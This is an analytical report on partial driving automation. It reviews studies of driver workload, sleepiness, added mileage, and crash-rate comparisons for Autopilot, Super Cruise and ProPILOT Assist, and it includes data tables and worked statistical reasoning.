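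The heart measurements may also have missed some relief. The researchers subtracted each driver's readings in the first two minutes of a drive from those in the rest of the drive. If automation was already on in those two minutes, the subtraction would cancel out any immediate relief.

In the later Utah study with commuters, Strayer and colleagues tested 30 drivers before and after their weeks of practice. Reaction times in milliseconds were:

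| Highway | Driving mode | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, busy | Manual | 431 | 419 |
| Straight, busy | Automated | 476 | 439 |
| Curving, mountainous | Manual | 435 | 434 |
| Curving, mountainous | Automated | 483 | 479 |

Drivers reacted about 40 milliseconds more slowly with automation on, and they missed slightly more vibrations. The EEG showed no effect of automation, but the researchers acknowledged that it was less sensitive to differences between driving conditions.

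Strayer and colleagues concluded that drivers were paying more attention to the road with automation, which left them less capacity to respond to the vibrations. On the straight highway, the gap in reaction time between automated and manual driving shrank from 45 to 20 milliseconds with practice, which they interpreted as a loss of attention. But the drivers might have become better at supervising, so that the same amount of watching took less effort. The reaction times fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for safety.

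Researchers also filmed these commutes, and once a week they told the drivers not to use automation for a day. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, found no significant difference in visible signs of fatigue, such as yawning and heavy eyelids, between driving with automation and driving on those manual days.

### Why drivers feel relief that instruments miss

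Owners' reports differ from instrument measurements partly because researchers have mostly tested newcomers to the technology, while the people who report relief are owners. Newcomers have to learn the controls and judge whether each small movement of the car is normal while a stranger watches them. This could cancel out the effort they save by not steering.

*Automated driving reduces perceived workload* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019) compared drivers new to automation with experienced Tesla owners on real roads. The owners felt that automation reduced their workload, while the newcomers felt no difference. But a detection task indicated a higher mental load with automation than with manual driving, especially in complex traffic. The researchers concluded that drivers underestimate how demanding it is to monitor the car attentively. The study had only 16 participants, and it can't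 show whether experience makes automation feel less demanding or whether people who find it less demanding are more likely to buy a Tesla.

A 20-minute drive may also be too short for a driver to become tired enough to benefit from help, and the Utah researchers required participants to have slept at least six hours. In *Acclimatizing to automation* (Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), nine test drivers from a car company used Autopilot for 64 minutes on British motorways. They rated their workload at only 19 out of 100, and both this rating and their heart rate fell over time. The study had no manual drive for comparison, so the drivers may just have been getting used to the test.

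Some kinds of relief might never show up in heart rate or reaction times. A driver may value resting her ankle, or not having to keep judging the gap to the next car. Her report is then the best evidence of how she feels, although it can't establish that she will react faster.

A driver may spend the effort that automation saves on something else. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) found no significant difference in workload between manual and partially automated driving, but drivers looked away from the road and did unrelated tasks more often with automation on. A driver who uses the freed time for messaging could have the same total workload as before while giving less attention to the road.

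The short drives with newcomers therefore don't refute what owners say about long trips. To test those claims, researchers would need to ask experienced users to drive the same route for several hours, with and without automation, and then measure how well they drive by hand.

### When easier driving is safer

Reducing a driver's effort does not always make driving safer. She may have more to do than she can do well in heavy traffic, but on an empty road she may need some work to keep her attention from drifting. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) presents underload, or having too little to do, as a possible reason drivers perform worse after only a few minutes of automation, which is too soon for fatigue to explain it.

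NC State's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) describes two experiments. In the first, drivers took over fastest when they had been answering conversational prompts about driving, though prompts on other subjects were still better than none. In the second, drivers also had a mentally demanding task. They performed worse overall, and the prompts made almost no difference.

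Drivers can also use their spare capacity to notice more of their surroundings. In a military study reviewed by de Winter and colleagues, 12 drivers who had been told to look for objects along the route spotted 47% of them in an automated convoy and 39% when driving manually. Forty-seven of the Tesla drivers whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed said they were more aware of their surroundings with Autopilot on. But the review found that awareness got worse when drivers with automation did other tasks.

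So automation should help most where driving is hard and the system still works well, as in a slow traffic jam. Yet Cooper and colleagues found that the Utah commuters tended to use automation less as conditions became more demanding. The most common demanding condition was traffic that slowed them down. Using automation less may have been wise if they didn't trust the car in those conditions, but it also means they got less relief when they had the most to gain from it than when driving was already easy.

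### Longer trips and more miles

Relief can also change how much people drive. A press report quoted in Legally Sociable's *If automated vehicles lead to more miles driven* (2021) describes a survey of 630 Tesla owners by Hardman and his colleague Debapriya Chakraborty. Owners with Autopilot drove an average of 4,888 more miles a year than similar owners without it, which is about 80 extra hours at 60 mph.

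The researchers adjusted for income, commute and the type of community where owners lived, but they could not adjust for everything that makes someone drive a lot. For example, two owners with the same income and commute may differ greatly in how often they visit distant relatives, and the one who visits more has a better reason to pay for Autopilot. Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn (2021) titled their policy brief *Partially Automated Vehicles Are Increasing Vehicle Miles Traveled*, but a later UC Davis summary says the earlier study did not determine whether Autopilot caused the extra driving.

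Asking owners how their own travel has changed avoids some of this problem. *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles*, from the UC Institute of Transportation Studies, describes a survey in which 36% of 628 Autopilot users reported more long-distance travel. This is better evidence that Autopilot prompts some trips, and it fits what owners say about feeling less strained. Still, owners may credit Autopilot with trips they took because they had a new car. A household may also use the Tesla for trips it used to make in another car, which raises the Tesla's mileage without raising the household's total.

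An experiment could separate these explanations. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2023) describes an experiment that gave 43 households in the Sacramento area a chauffeur for a week or two, to imitate owning a driverless car, and recorded their travel in the weeks before and after. Comparing each household with itself largely removes self-selection. But people with a chauffeur don't have to supervise the driving, so their extra travel is a poor estimate of how much partial automation would add. A similar trial could switch partial automation on and off in the same cars for months at a time and count the miles on every car in the household.

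Whether the extra miles outweigh a safety benefit depends heavily on how many extra miles automation causes. Suppose 1,000 drivers each cover 12,500 miles a year and have two crashes per million miles, or 25 crashes a year in total. Suppose also that partial automation cuts their crash rate by 10%, to 1.8 per million miles.

| Extra miles per driver caused by automation | Total miles | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
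| None | 12.5 million | 22.5 |
| 1,222 (a quarter of the survey difference) | 13.7 million | 24.7 |
| 4,888 (all of it) | 17.4 million | 31.3 |

The benefit disappears if each driver travels about 1,390 extra miles. If automation causes the whole difference in the survey, crashes rise by 25%. The last row probably overstates the number of crashes, because long trips are mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. If the extra miles are half as risky as the rest, there are 26.9 crashes, still slightly more than before.

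The extra miles could also be riskier than average if drivers add them to the end of a long day. One of the Tesla drivers Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed had briefly nodded off after 17 or 18 hours on the road.

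## Whether automation makes drivers sleepier

Partial automation could make a driver who has been on the road for 17 hours even sleepier by leaving her little to do. It could also save her life by keeping the car in its lane when her eyes close. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on whether automation makes drivers sleepier, but hardly any on whether it protects those who nod off.

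### Measuring sleepiness

The simplest measure is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (extremely sleepy and fighting sleep). The European Union recognizes it as the criterion for driver drowsiness, according to *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025). *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving* (Castritius, Schubert and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that only scores of 7 or more are critical for safety, because behavior and physiology rarely change at lower scores.

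The other common measures are physical.

| Measure | What researchers record | Sign of sleepiness | What it can miss or mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSS | The driver's own rating | 7 or higher | Drivers who misjudge themselves or expect automation to be dull |
| Blink duration | How long the eyelids stay shut in each blink | Longer blinks | A sleepy driver who stares without blinking |
| PERCLOS | The percentage of time that the eyes are closed, usually over a minute or more | A higher percentage | A single short sleep, or eyes hidden by glare or sunglasses |
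| EEG | Alpha and theta waves at the scalp | More of both | Theta also rises with mental effort, and alpha rises when a driver is less engaged with what she sees |

A two-second sleep can be fatal on a highway, but it adds only about 3 percentage points to PERCLOS over a minute. These measures also vary a lot between people, as Åkerstedt, Ingre and colleagues found, so it is more reliable to compare measurements from the same driver.

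Drivers are unreliable judges of their own sleepiness, but studies differ on whether they overestimate or underestimate it. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* (2026) describes a road study of 61 normally rested people, who tended to rate themselves as drowsier than the researchers did. Their ratings identified 64% to 74% of drowsy periods, with a false-alarm rate of 22% to 32%. By contrast, in a study described in AAA Western and Central New York's *Asleep At the Wheel*, 75% of drivers who rated their drowsiness as low were moderately or severely drowsy.

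In the road study, weaving within the lane reliably distinguished alert drivers from drowsy ones. *Detecting Driver Sleepiness Using Consumer Wearable Devices* (2022) notes that weaving indicates little about the driver when the car is steering itself. Researchers who compare manual and automated driving therefore have to rely on the less certain measures, preferably several at once, since combining them improved accuracy.

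### How many crashes involve drowsy drivers

Macek (2026), in *Wake Up Call 2026 Update*, a report for the association of American state highway safety offices, gives two figures for deaths in drowsy-driving crashes in 2023. The official count, based on police reports, is 633. The estimate from a statistical model built on detailed crash investigations is 6,326, about ten times as many.

The higher figure is more believable. Police can't test for sleepiness as they can for alcohol, and a crash tends to wake the driver. Video also suggests that police miss most cases. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* used video of drivers' eyes in the one to three minutes before 701 crashes, most of them fairly minor. It found drowsiness in about 9% of all the crashes and 11% of those serious enough to report to the police. It excluded another 204 crashes, mainly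 because glare, sunglasses or poor video hid the driver's eyes.

The model's estimate is that 17.6% of fatal crashes from 2017 to 2021 involved a drowsy driver, which Macek calls probably the best available figure. Partial automation could therefore prevent at most that share of fatal crashes by making drivers less drowsy. The real share would be well below 17.6%, because some drowsy drivers would have crashed anyway and the system can only help where people use it. Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, an analysis of 47 vehicles, found that drivers used it mostly on motorways.

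The harm from making drivers sleepier has no similar limit. Macek reports that people are drowsy during only about 1.57% of driving, which leaves plenty of room for an increase. Many people are also willing to drive while drowsy. The National Sleep Foundation estimates that nearly 35 million American adults do so at least once a month (Walford, 2026, *61% of Drivers Has Driven While Drowsy, NSF Finds*).

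### Two hours on a Swedish motorway

The most useful study of partial automation and sleepiness is *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness* (Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues, 2021), which compared manual driving with partial automation among 89 drivers on a public motorway. The daytime drives followed a full night's sleep. Before the night drives, participants had been awake since early morning, according to *The eego™ sports project showcase*, a web page by ANT Neuro, which supplied the EEG equipment. Each drive lasted about two hours, and a professional safety driver sat beside the participant with a second set of controls.

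Driving at night made people rate themselves as much sleepier, and it also affected their blinks, PERCLOS, pupils and heart rate. Automation had a smaller effect. It slightly raised drivers' sleepiness ratings, lengthened their blinks, shrank their pupils, slowed their hearts and increased their alpha and theta waves. The higher sleepiness came mainly from the night drives, and automation had little or no harmful effect on fatigue during the day.

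Some of these changes could have happened without any extra sleepiness. A slower heart rate, for example, may just reflect less movement. But longer blinks, higher ratings and an increase in both kinds of brain wave are harder to explain without it, so automation probably did make the drivers somewhat sleepier. The extra sleepiness may not have been enough to keep their eyes closed for much longer, since the researchers' summary lists PERCLOS among the effects of night driving but not of automation.

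The night drives combined darkness, a late hour and a long time awake. The experiment therefore can't show whether automation would affect a night-shift worker who had slept all day, or a parent driving at noon after a night up with a baby.

### In the simulator

Simulator experiments have found larger effects, even by day. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments at a NASA laboratory with 59 people in total. Each person drove manually for about 48 minutes and supervised a self-driving car for the same length of time, in random order. They kept both hands on the wheel in each condition and pressed a button whenever they saw a road sign. In the third experiment, people listened to a playlist they had chosen.

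After each drive, participants rated their sleepiness and took a five-minute reaction test. The researchers counted a lapse whenever someone took more than half a second to respond. During the drives, they counted slow rolling eye movements, which are typical of people falling asleep.

| Experiment | Driving | KSS rating | Slow eye movements | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no music | Manual | 5.35 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
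| 1, no music | Automated | 6.88 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| 2, no music | Manual | 5.45 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2, no music | Automated | 6.63 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 3, own music | Manual | 4.74 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3, own music | Automated | 5.89 | 5.8 | 0.5 |

People were sleepier after supervising the car in all three experiments. Without music, the average sleepiness rating came close to 7, where sleepiness starts to matter for safety. With music, the differences in ratings and eye movements remained, but the difference in lapses disappeared. Music may not be the reason, because the experiment with music used different people from the first two.

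Average reaction times were 16 milliseconds longer after automation in the first experiment and 22 milliseconds longer in the second, though only the second difference was statistically significant. Flynn-Evans and colleagues compare a slowing of 15 milliseconds to the effect of a blood alcohol level of about 0.05%. At 70 mph, a car travels about two feet in 22 milliseconds, so the extra lapses are more worrying than the increase in average reaction time.

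The setting was very dull. Participants sat in a dim, quiet room and watched a flat country road on a 32-inch television. They could not eat, drink, chew gum or talk to the researcher. The car never needed their help, so they had little reason to keep watching closely. Alpha and theta waves did not differ consistently in strength between manual and automated driving, which is a reason for some caution about the other results.

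A simulator experiment by Saxby and colleagues (2013), cited by Flynn-Evans and colleagues, tested whether passive fatigue makes people drive worse. People whose only task was to monitor the automation and respond to its failures were slower to brake and steer in a sudden emergency than people who had been driving manually. They were also more likely to crash into a van. But the people monitoring the automation also had to take over from the car, so the takeover itself may have caused some of the delay.

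*Tiredness and level 3*, a report from the German insurers' accident research group (UDV), describes how Tobias Vogelpohl and Mark Vollrath tested a higher level of automation on 60 people in Germany. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, so drivers did not have to supervise it. Half the participants had slept just under five hours and drove in the evening. The others had slept almost eight hours and drove during the day. Trained assessors watched the drivers' faces and upper bodies on camera and rated how tired they were.

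| Driving | Time until half the rested drivers were moderately tired | Time until half the short-sleeping drivers were moderately tired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Not reached in about an hour | About 40 minutes |
| Automated | About 35 minutes | About 20 minutes |

Some of the people in the automated car fell asleep. But the rating scale may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. Sitting upright with both hands on the wheel counted as a sign of alertness, and resting the head or stretching counted as a sign of tiredness. A driver with her hands free can rest her head or stretch just because she is comfortable.

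The participants also had no phone and nothing else to do. They did not even have to supervise the car, a task that may help keep drivers awake. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, tested 23 adults on a track and found them sleepier in Level 3 than in Level 2 or manual driving. The German results are therefore a poor guide to how quickly drivers tire with partial automation.

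### Truck drivers and commuters

Two road studies found no clear increase in sleepiness. Castritius and colleagues studied ten professional drivers on the motorway between Munich and Nuremberg. The trucks drove in pairs, and the rear truck followed the front one automatically while its driver monitored the traffic. Each trip took about two hours, and the drivers also made the same trip in an ordinary truck.

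The drivers' KSS ratings rose during the trips, but did not differ significantly between platoon driving and ordinary driving. The highest average rating for any driver was 5.5, after ordinary driving. Some drivers also reported a low point partway through a trip, which was, if anything, worse in the ordinary truck (average rating 5.8) than in the rear truck of the platoon (4.1).

With only ten drivers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A researcher rode with one driver in each platoon, and traffic and technical problems kept interrupting the automation. Platooning was planned for only 82 of the 145 kilometers. One driver said he stayed focused because the system wasn't mature yet. Another expected that eight or nine hours at the wheel would "definitely be different."

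Castritius and colleagues also cite a 45-minute simulator study in which truck drivers were sleepier with full automation but not with partial automation, where the truck controlled its speed and the driver still steered. Drivers may get sleepier because they no longer steer. If so, lane centering could have the same effect.

In the other road study, commuters in Utah showed no significant increase in visible fatigue. Cooper and colleagues point out that laboratory experiments often prevent drivers from doing what they would normally do to stay awake. The commuters could change the radio station, send a message or turn the system off. Some of these habits are dangerous, but they may keep a driver from dozing. But the daily commute is usually much shorter than the drives on which people fall asleep.

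### Causing sleepiness or exposing it

Automation could make a driver sleepier in two ways. Monitoring a car is monotonous, which could tire even a driver who started out fresh. Automation could also expose sleepiness from a short night or a late hour that the work of driving had been masking. If it only exposes existing sleepiness, it should have little effect on rested drivers.

The Swedish experiment supports the explanation that automation exposes sleepiness drivers already have, since it had little or no effect on rested drivers by day. Flynn-Evans and colleagues also prefer this explanation. Their participants slept only about six hours a night on average. In their second experiment, those who usually slept less had more slow eye movements while supervising the car, but there was no clear link with sleep when they drove manually. The pattern was weaker and not statistically significant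 in the first experiment, and it was absent in the third.

Other evidence suggests that automation also causes fatigue. Rested drivers in the German simulator became moderately tired within about 35 minutes when the car drove itself, while those who drove manually hardly tired. In the first two NASA experiments, everyone took the same reaction test after both drives, and people had more than twice as many lapses after automated driving. If automation had only revealed sleepiness that manual driving hides, the difference should have shrunk once everyone had the same task. But manual driving may have stimulated people, and the benefit may have lasted for a few minutes.

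*The Effect of Partial Sleep Deprivation and Time-on-Task* provides limited evidence from young people who drove in a simulator for 50 minutes. They were sleepier after a short night. Their sleepiness began to increase after about 20 minutes of driving, and it increased by a similar amount whether or not they had slept well. Monotony therefore seems to have made them sleepier, rather than just revealing the effects of a short night.

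Automation probably both exposes sleepiness that a driver already has and tires her by making her monitor the system. The first effect probably matters more on real roads by day, where there is usually something to look at. The cause affects what a tired driver should do. If the system has only exposed her sleepiness, switching it off may make her feel better but won't make up for lost sleep, so she needs to stop and sleep. If monitoring has tired her, steering for a while could help.

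### When the driver nods off

Partial automation may protect a driver during the seconds when she is asleep, so a sleepier driver is not necessarily more likely to crash. Brief involuntary sleeps tend to last only a few seconds (Weast, 2025, *Waking up to the risks of drowsy driving*), but that is long enough for an ordinary car to leave the road. For example, a six-foot-wide car in the middle of a 12-foot lane, traveling at 70 mph and pointing half a degree off course, crosses the lane line in a little over three seconds. Lane centering would probably keep the car in its lane, and adaptive cruise control would slow it for a slower vehicle ahead.

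A car that holds its lane may well be safer for someone who is going to drive home exhausted regardless of advice. This is a serious argument for partial automation, especially because sleepy people so often keep driving. In research described by AAA Western and Central New York, drivers who recognized that they were extremely drowsy still turned down 75% of their chances to take a break.

But lane centering also removes a warning. In an ordinary car, a rumble strip or a lane departure alert may wake a driver who falls asleep and drifts out of her lane. If the car stays in its lane, she may sleep for longer, until the car prompts her or meets something it can't handle. A stopped vehicle would then be even more dangerous to her than to a driver who is glancing at a screen but looks up every couple of seconds.

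A camera that detects closed eyes could replace the missing jolt. GM sells a monitoring feature that alerts drivers to drowsiness as well as distraction, according to Macek, whose report GM supported. How well a system protects a sleeping driver therefore depends heavily on how quickly it detects sleep and what it does if the driver doesn't wake.

Drivers might also rely on this protection and set off when they would otherwise have rested. Weast reports that Tesla's cars began prompting drivers who seemed drowsy to turn on Full Self-Driving, which conflicts with Tesla's own instructions to drivers. She argues that tired drivers should not rely on partial automation to compensate for their fatigue. The prompt could help a driver who would have kept going anyway, but it could harm one who would otherwise have stopped.

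Nobody has directly measured whether the protection outweighs the extra sleepiness. Ahlström and colleagues left the question open, and in an interview on ANT Neuro's page Ahlström said it was difficult to speculate about the effect on fatigue-related crashes. Flynn-Evans and colleagues cite news reports of people asleep at the wheel with partial automation on, but these don't settle the question because the system may have caused those drivers to fall asleep, or may have prevented a crash when they would have fallen asleep in any car.

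Researchers could get a first answer by having sleep-deprived people drive a simulator for several hours, with and without the system, and occasionally putting a stopped vehicle in their path. They would need to count both lane departures and collisions with the stopped vehicles, because the first measure alone would make automation look too good and the second alone would make it look too bad.

### Long trips, owners and free choice

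Many owners say that partial automation leaves them less tired, but the experiments on sleepiness have barely tested the long trips they have in mind. The Swedish and German road trips lasted about two hours, and the simulator drives an hour or less. Drives this short can't show whether the effort saved early in a six-hour trip would leave a driver more alert at the end, or whether the boredom would keep building up.

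Experience could matter too. The Utah commuters were new to partial automation, and the truck drivers had only just trained on their system. A driver who has used partial automation for two years may be more relaxed with it, and so more likely to doze. But she may also have learned that it makes her sleepy on empty roads after dinner, and may choose to drive by hand there.

In most of the experiments, the researchers decided when people used automation. This makes the comparison fair, but owners can turn the system on or off when they like, such as in a traffic jam or when they start to yawn. In the Safe-D analysis, drivers used partial automation at about the same times of day as they drove in general, so they don't seem to save it for late at night. But time of day is only a rough guide to sleepiness, and the analysis doesn't show how tired drivers were when they switched the system on.

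*Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025) describes a plan for a larger study that should help answer this question. The researchers will use recordings of more than 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months, to compare drowsiness with the system on and off. They will also check whether drivers turn it on when they are becoming drowsy. If they do, drivers will look sleepier with the system on even if it has no effect on sleepiness. To separate this pattern from any effect of the system itself, researchers could add manual days like those in the Utah study, choose them at random, and include long trips and night drives.

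## Comparing cars that have the system with cars that do not

Experiments on attention and sleepiness isolate one effect of partial automation at a time, whereas crash records reflect all its effects on real roads together, including steadier steering and following distances. One way to use these records is to compare cars that have partial automation with similar cars that don't.

### How the comparison works

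Carmakers have often sold partial automation as an option, so the same model exists with and without it. The manufacturer can use a car's vehicle identification number to look up which options it has. Researchers match these numbers to police reports or insurance claims, count the crashes in each group, and divide by the miles driven or the years insured. They then adjust for differences such as the driver's age and the state where the car is kept.

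The result is usually a rate ratio, which is the crash rate of cars with the system divided by the rate of cars without it. A ratio of 0.8 means 20% fewer crashes, and 1.2 means 20% more.

This comparison includes all of a car's crashes, whether or not the system was on, so the system doesn't look safer just because drivers tend to use it on easy roads. It also includes effects that last after the system is turned off, such as drivers being out of practice at steering or less tired at the end of a trip.

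People who pay for partial automation may drive differently from people who don't, and their cars may have other extra equipment. Owners also drive most of their miles with the system off, which makes any effect harder to see.

### Insurance claims

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of the IIHS, studies insurance claims. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) covers BMW and Mini cars over about 8 million insured vehicle years, where one insured vehicle year is one car insured for one year. BMW sold its features in packages, each adding to the one before. The table gives the change in the number of claims compared with cars that had none of these features.

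| Package | Damage to other people's property | Damage to the driver's own car | Injuries to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking and warnings | −12.8% | −7.0% | −18.9% |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | −24.7% | −6.7% | −25.9% |
| The same, plus lane centering and a cross-traffic alert | −25.0% | −8.6% | −31.0% |

The claims in the first column of results are the most relevant to rear-end crashes, because a driver who hits the car ahead usually has to pay for its repair. Adaptive cruise control seemed to double the reduction in these claims, but lane centering added almost nothing. If the last two estimates are treated as independent, the rate ratio between the two packages is about 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.85 to 1.16, which is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm from lane centering. The injury estimates are even less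 certain.

Even the apparent benefit of adaptive cruise control is doubtful. Cicchino (2024) points out in *Convenience or safety system?* that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking. It used radar and a camera instead of radar alone, and on some models it worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph.

HLDI also studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019. Property damage claims were 8% lower for Rogues with emergency braking, and neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist reduced them further.

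Claims data don't show what kind of road a crash happened on, so a benefit on highways could easily go unnoticed among the many claims for scrapes in parking lots.

### Police-reported crashes

Jessica Cicchino, who leads research at the IIHS, looked for a benefit that might not have shown up in the claims data. She matched the same BMW and Nissan models to police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

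Cicchino counted only the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. These were rear-end crashes in which the study car hit the vehicle ahead, and lane-departure crashes, meaning single-vehicle crashes and sideswipes between vehicles going in the same direction. She excluded lane-departure crashes in which the driver was changing lanes, merging or turning. Her main analysis covered limited-access roads, such as interstates, which have ramps instead of intersections.

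On these roads, Rogues with emergency braking alone had about half as many rear-end crashes per mile as Rogues without it (rate ratio 0.51). Comparing cars that have partial automation with cars that have neither system would count the benefit of emergency braking as a benefit of partial automation. Cicchino therefore compared cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the relevant crash avoidance system.

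| Model and crash type | Roads | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end | Limited-access | 0.74 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| Rogue, rear-end | Speed limit of 35 mph or less | 0.57 | 0.41 to 0.80 |
| Rogue, lane departure | Limited-access | 0.75 | 0.56 to 1.00 |
| Rogue, lane departure | Speed limit of 35 mph or less | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Rogue, lane departure | Limited-access, in the dark | 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.94 |
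| BMW, lane departure | Limited-access | 0.89 | 0.68 to 1.17 |

Judging by the limited-access roads alone, ProPILOT Assist seems to prevent about a quarter of both kinds of crash. The crash counts are small, though. Rogues with the system had 73 rear-end crashes on these roads, in roughly 800 million miles of driving of all kinds.

The IIHS news release and Cicchino's report give different lane departure figures for Rogues with both ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention. The news release gives a rate 44% below that of unequipped Rogues, while the report gives a rate ratio of 0.66, or 34% lower. The report's figure is more believable because it is consistent with Cicchino's other results. Lane departure prevention alone had a ratio of 0.89, and adding ProPILOT Assist multiplied this by 0.75, which gives 0.67.

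### Slow roads as a negative control

A negative control is a condition in which the system can't have an effect, so any difference between the groups must come from something else. Cicchino used roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less as the negative control. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT Assist can center the car only when it is following another vehicle, and drivers seldom use such systems on local streets.

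On slow roads, the ratio for rear-end crashes was 0.57, an even bigger difference than on highways. It should have been close to 1 if ProPILOT Assist were the reason for the lower crash rate. Slow roads are not a perfect control, because adaptive cruise control works at low speeds too. But even if owners used the system for a tenth of their slow-road miles and never had a rear-end crash while using it, the ratio would fall only to 0.90. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist must have crashed less mainly for other reasons.

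Better headlights are one likely reason. Rogues of this age had headlights that the IIHS rates as poor unless the buyer chose a premium package. Cicchino worked out from Nissan's marketing materials that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better headlights. This fits the especially low rate of lane departures in the dark.

Headlights probably don't fully explain the differences. In earlier IIHS research, cars with headlights rated acceptable had about 15% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than cars with poor ones, much less than the 43% difference for Rogues in the dark. That 43% is based on only 21 crashes in Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, so the true difference could be much smaller. Even so, better headlights should do little to prevent rear-end crashes, because drivers can see the taillights ahead. The people who bought ProPILOT Assist may have been more careful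 drivers.

Dividing the highway ratio by the slow-road ratio could remove these other differences. If it did, the result for rear-end crashes, 0.74 ÷ 0.57 = 1.30, would mean that ProPILOT Assist raised the highway crash rate by 30%. The result for lane departures is 1.09. If the estimates are treated as independent, the intervals are about 0.8 to 2.0 for rear-end crashes and about 0.7 to 1.7 for lane departures.

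This is weak evidence of harm because the intervals are wide and because Cicchino knew the cars' total mileage but not their mileage on each type of road. Suppose that all driving is on either highways or slow roads, and that ordinary Rogues do 40% of their miles on highways. If Rogues with ProPILOT Assist do 46%, that difference alone would produce the 1.30. A gap of this size is plausible, since people who drive more on highways have more reason to buy the system.

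### Super Cruise and a newer study from Ohio

*Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared Cadillacs that had Super Cruise with Cadillacs that had similar crash avoidance systems but no Super Cruise. GM paid for the study and employed three of its five authors. The researchers began with 2,351 crashes in 12 states, but only 276 were suitable and happened on roads where Super Cruise works, and 18 of those involved a car that had it.

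Of the 18 crashes, 11 were of a type that Super Cruise might affect. For eight of these, GM's records showed whether the system was on, and it had been on at or around the time of one. Drivers used Super Cruise for about 18% of their distance on such roads, so if it made no difference, it would be on in about 1.4 of eight crashes on average. If it doubled the crash rate, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing no more than one such crash, so eight crashes are too few to distinguish a doubling from no effect.

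Leslie and colleagues also used a method that doesn't require mileage. They compared crashes that Super Cruise might affect with crashes in which another vehicle hit the Cadillac from behind. Cars that travel more in traffic should get hit from behind more often, so these crashes stand in for exposure. The formula is:

odds ratio = (relevant crashes ÷ control crashes, with Super Cruise) ÷ (relevant crashes ÷ control crashes, without it)

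When the control crashes came from the same roads, the odds ratio was 1.85 for sideswipes (confidence interval 0.63 to 5.44) and 0.60 for hitting the vehicle ahead (0.11 to 3.21). Both intervals are very wide. When the control was instead sideswipes on roads where Super Cruise doesn't work, the sideswipe ratio fell to 1.07. The cars with Super Cruise seem to have had more sideswipes everywhere, which points to a difference in the drivers or the cars. Being hit from behind is also an imperfect control, since a car that brakes more smoothly might get hit less often.

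A convincing study would have to be far larger. Leslie and colleagues calculated that researchers would need 14,542 relevant crashes for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit from Super Cruise, but their largest test of this kind had 73. The calculation assumes that Super Cruise prevents 20% of relevant crashes while it is on, that drivers use it for 20% of their miles, and that a quarter of the cars have it.

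In *Development of Safety Performance Function Based on Vehicle Automation Levels*, Kidando, Kitali and Ngereza (2026) report a much stronger result: cars with driver assistance had about 54% fewer rear-end crashes on Ohio interstates between 2017 and 2023. But they count automatic emergency braking as driver assistance. In Cicchino's study of Rogues, emergency braking alone was associated with a 49% reduction, so partial automation may have contributed little or nothing to the Ohio figure.

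### How low use hides an effect

Drivers vary widely in how much they use partial automation. In a trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist cited by Cicchino, drivers used it for an average of 8% to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the software version. Individual drivers' use ranged from 0.2% to 65%.

For Super Cruise, Cicchino gives an average of 40% among drivers who used it at all. She cites a study by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues. *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data* reports that the system was on for 18% of highway distance across all 2,642 cars that had it. In 28% of the cars, nobody ever turned it on. If those cars covered about as much highway distance as the others, the average among users was about 25%. LeBlanc and colleagues found a share of 45% when they counted only stretches where the system was available, with visible lane lines and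 adaptive cruise control already on.

People can use these systems much more when encouraged. Sanbonmatsu and Strayer (2023) report that researchers advised the Utah commuters to turn on automation on the interstate whenever they thought it was safe, and the commuters used it more than 70% of the time.

The share of use determines how much of an effect will appear when researchers compare whole groups of cars. Let u be the share of relevant miles driven with the system on, and let r be the crash rate with it on divided by the rate the same drivers would have had on those miles without it. If the system doesn't affect the remaining miles, then:

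fleet rate ratio = (u × r) + (1 − u) = 1 + u(r − 1)

| Share of miles with the system on | Fleet ratio if the system halves the crash rate in use | If it raises the rate by 50% | If it doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 18% | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

These studies could have missed a serious problem. If a system made drivers 50% more likely to crash while using it, but they used it for only a tenth of their miles, their overall crash rate would rise by 5%, which is too small an increase for any of the studies to have detected.

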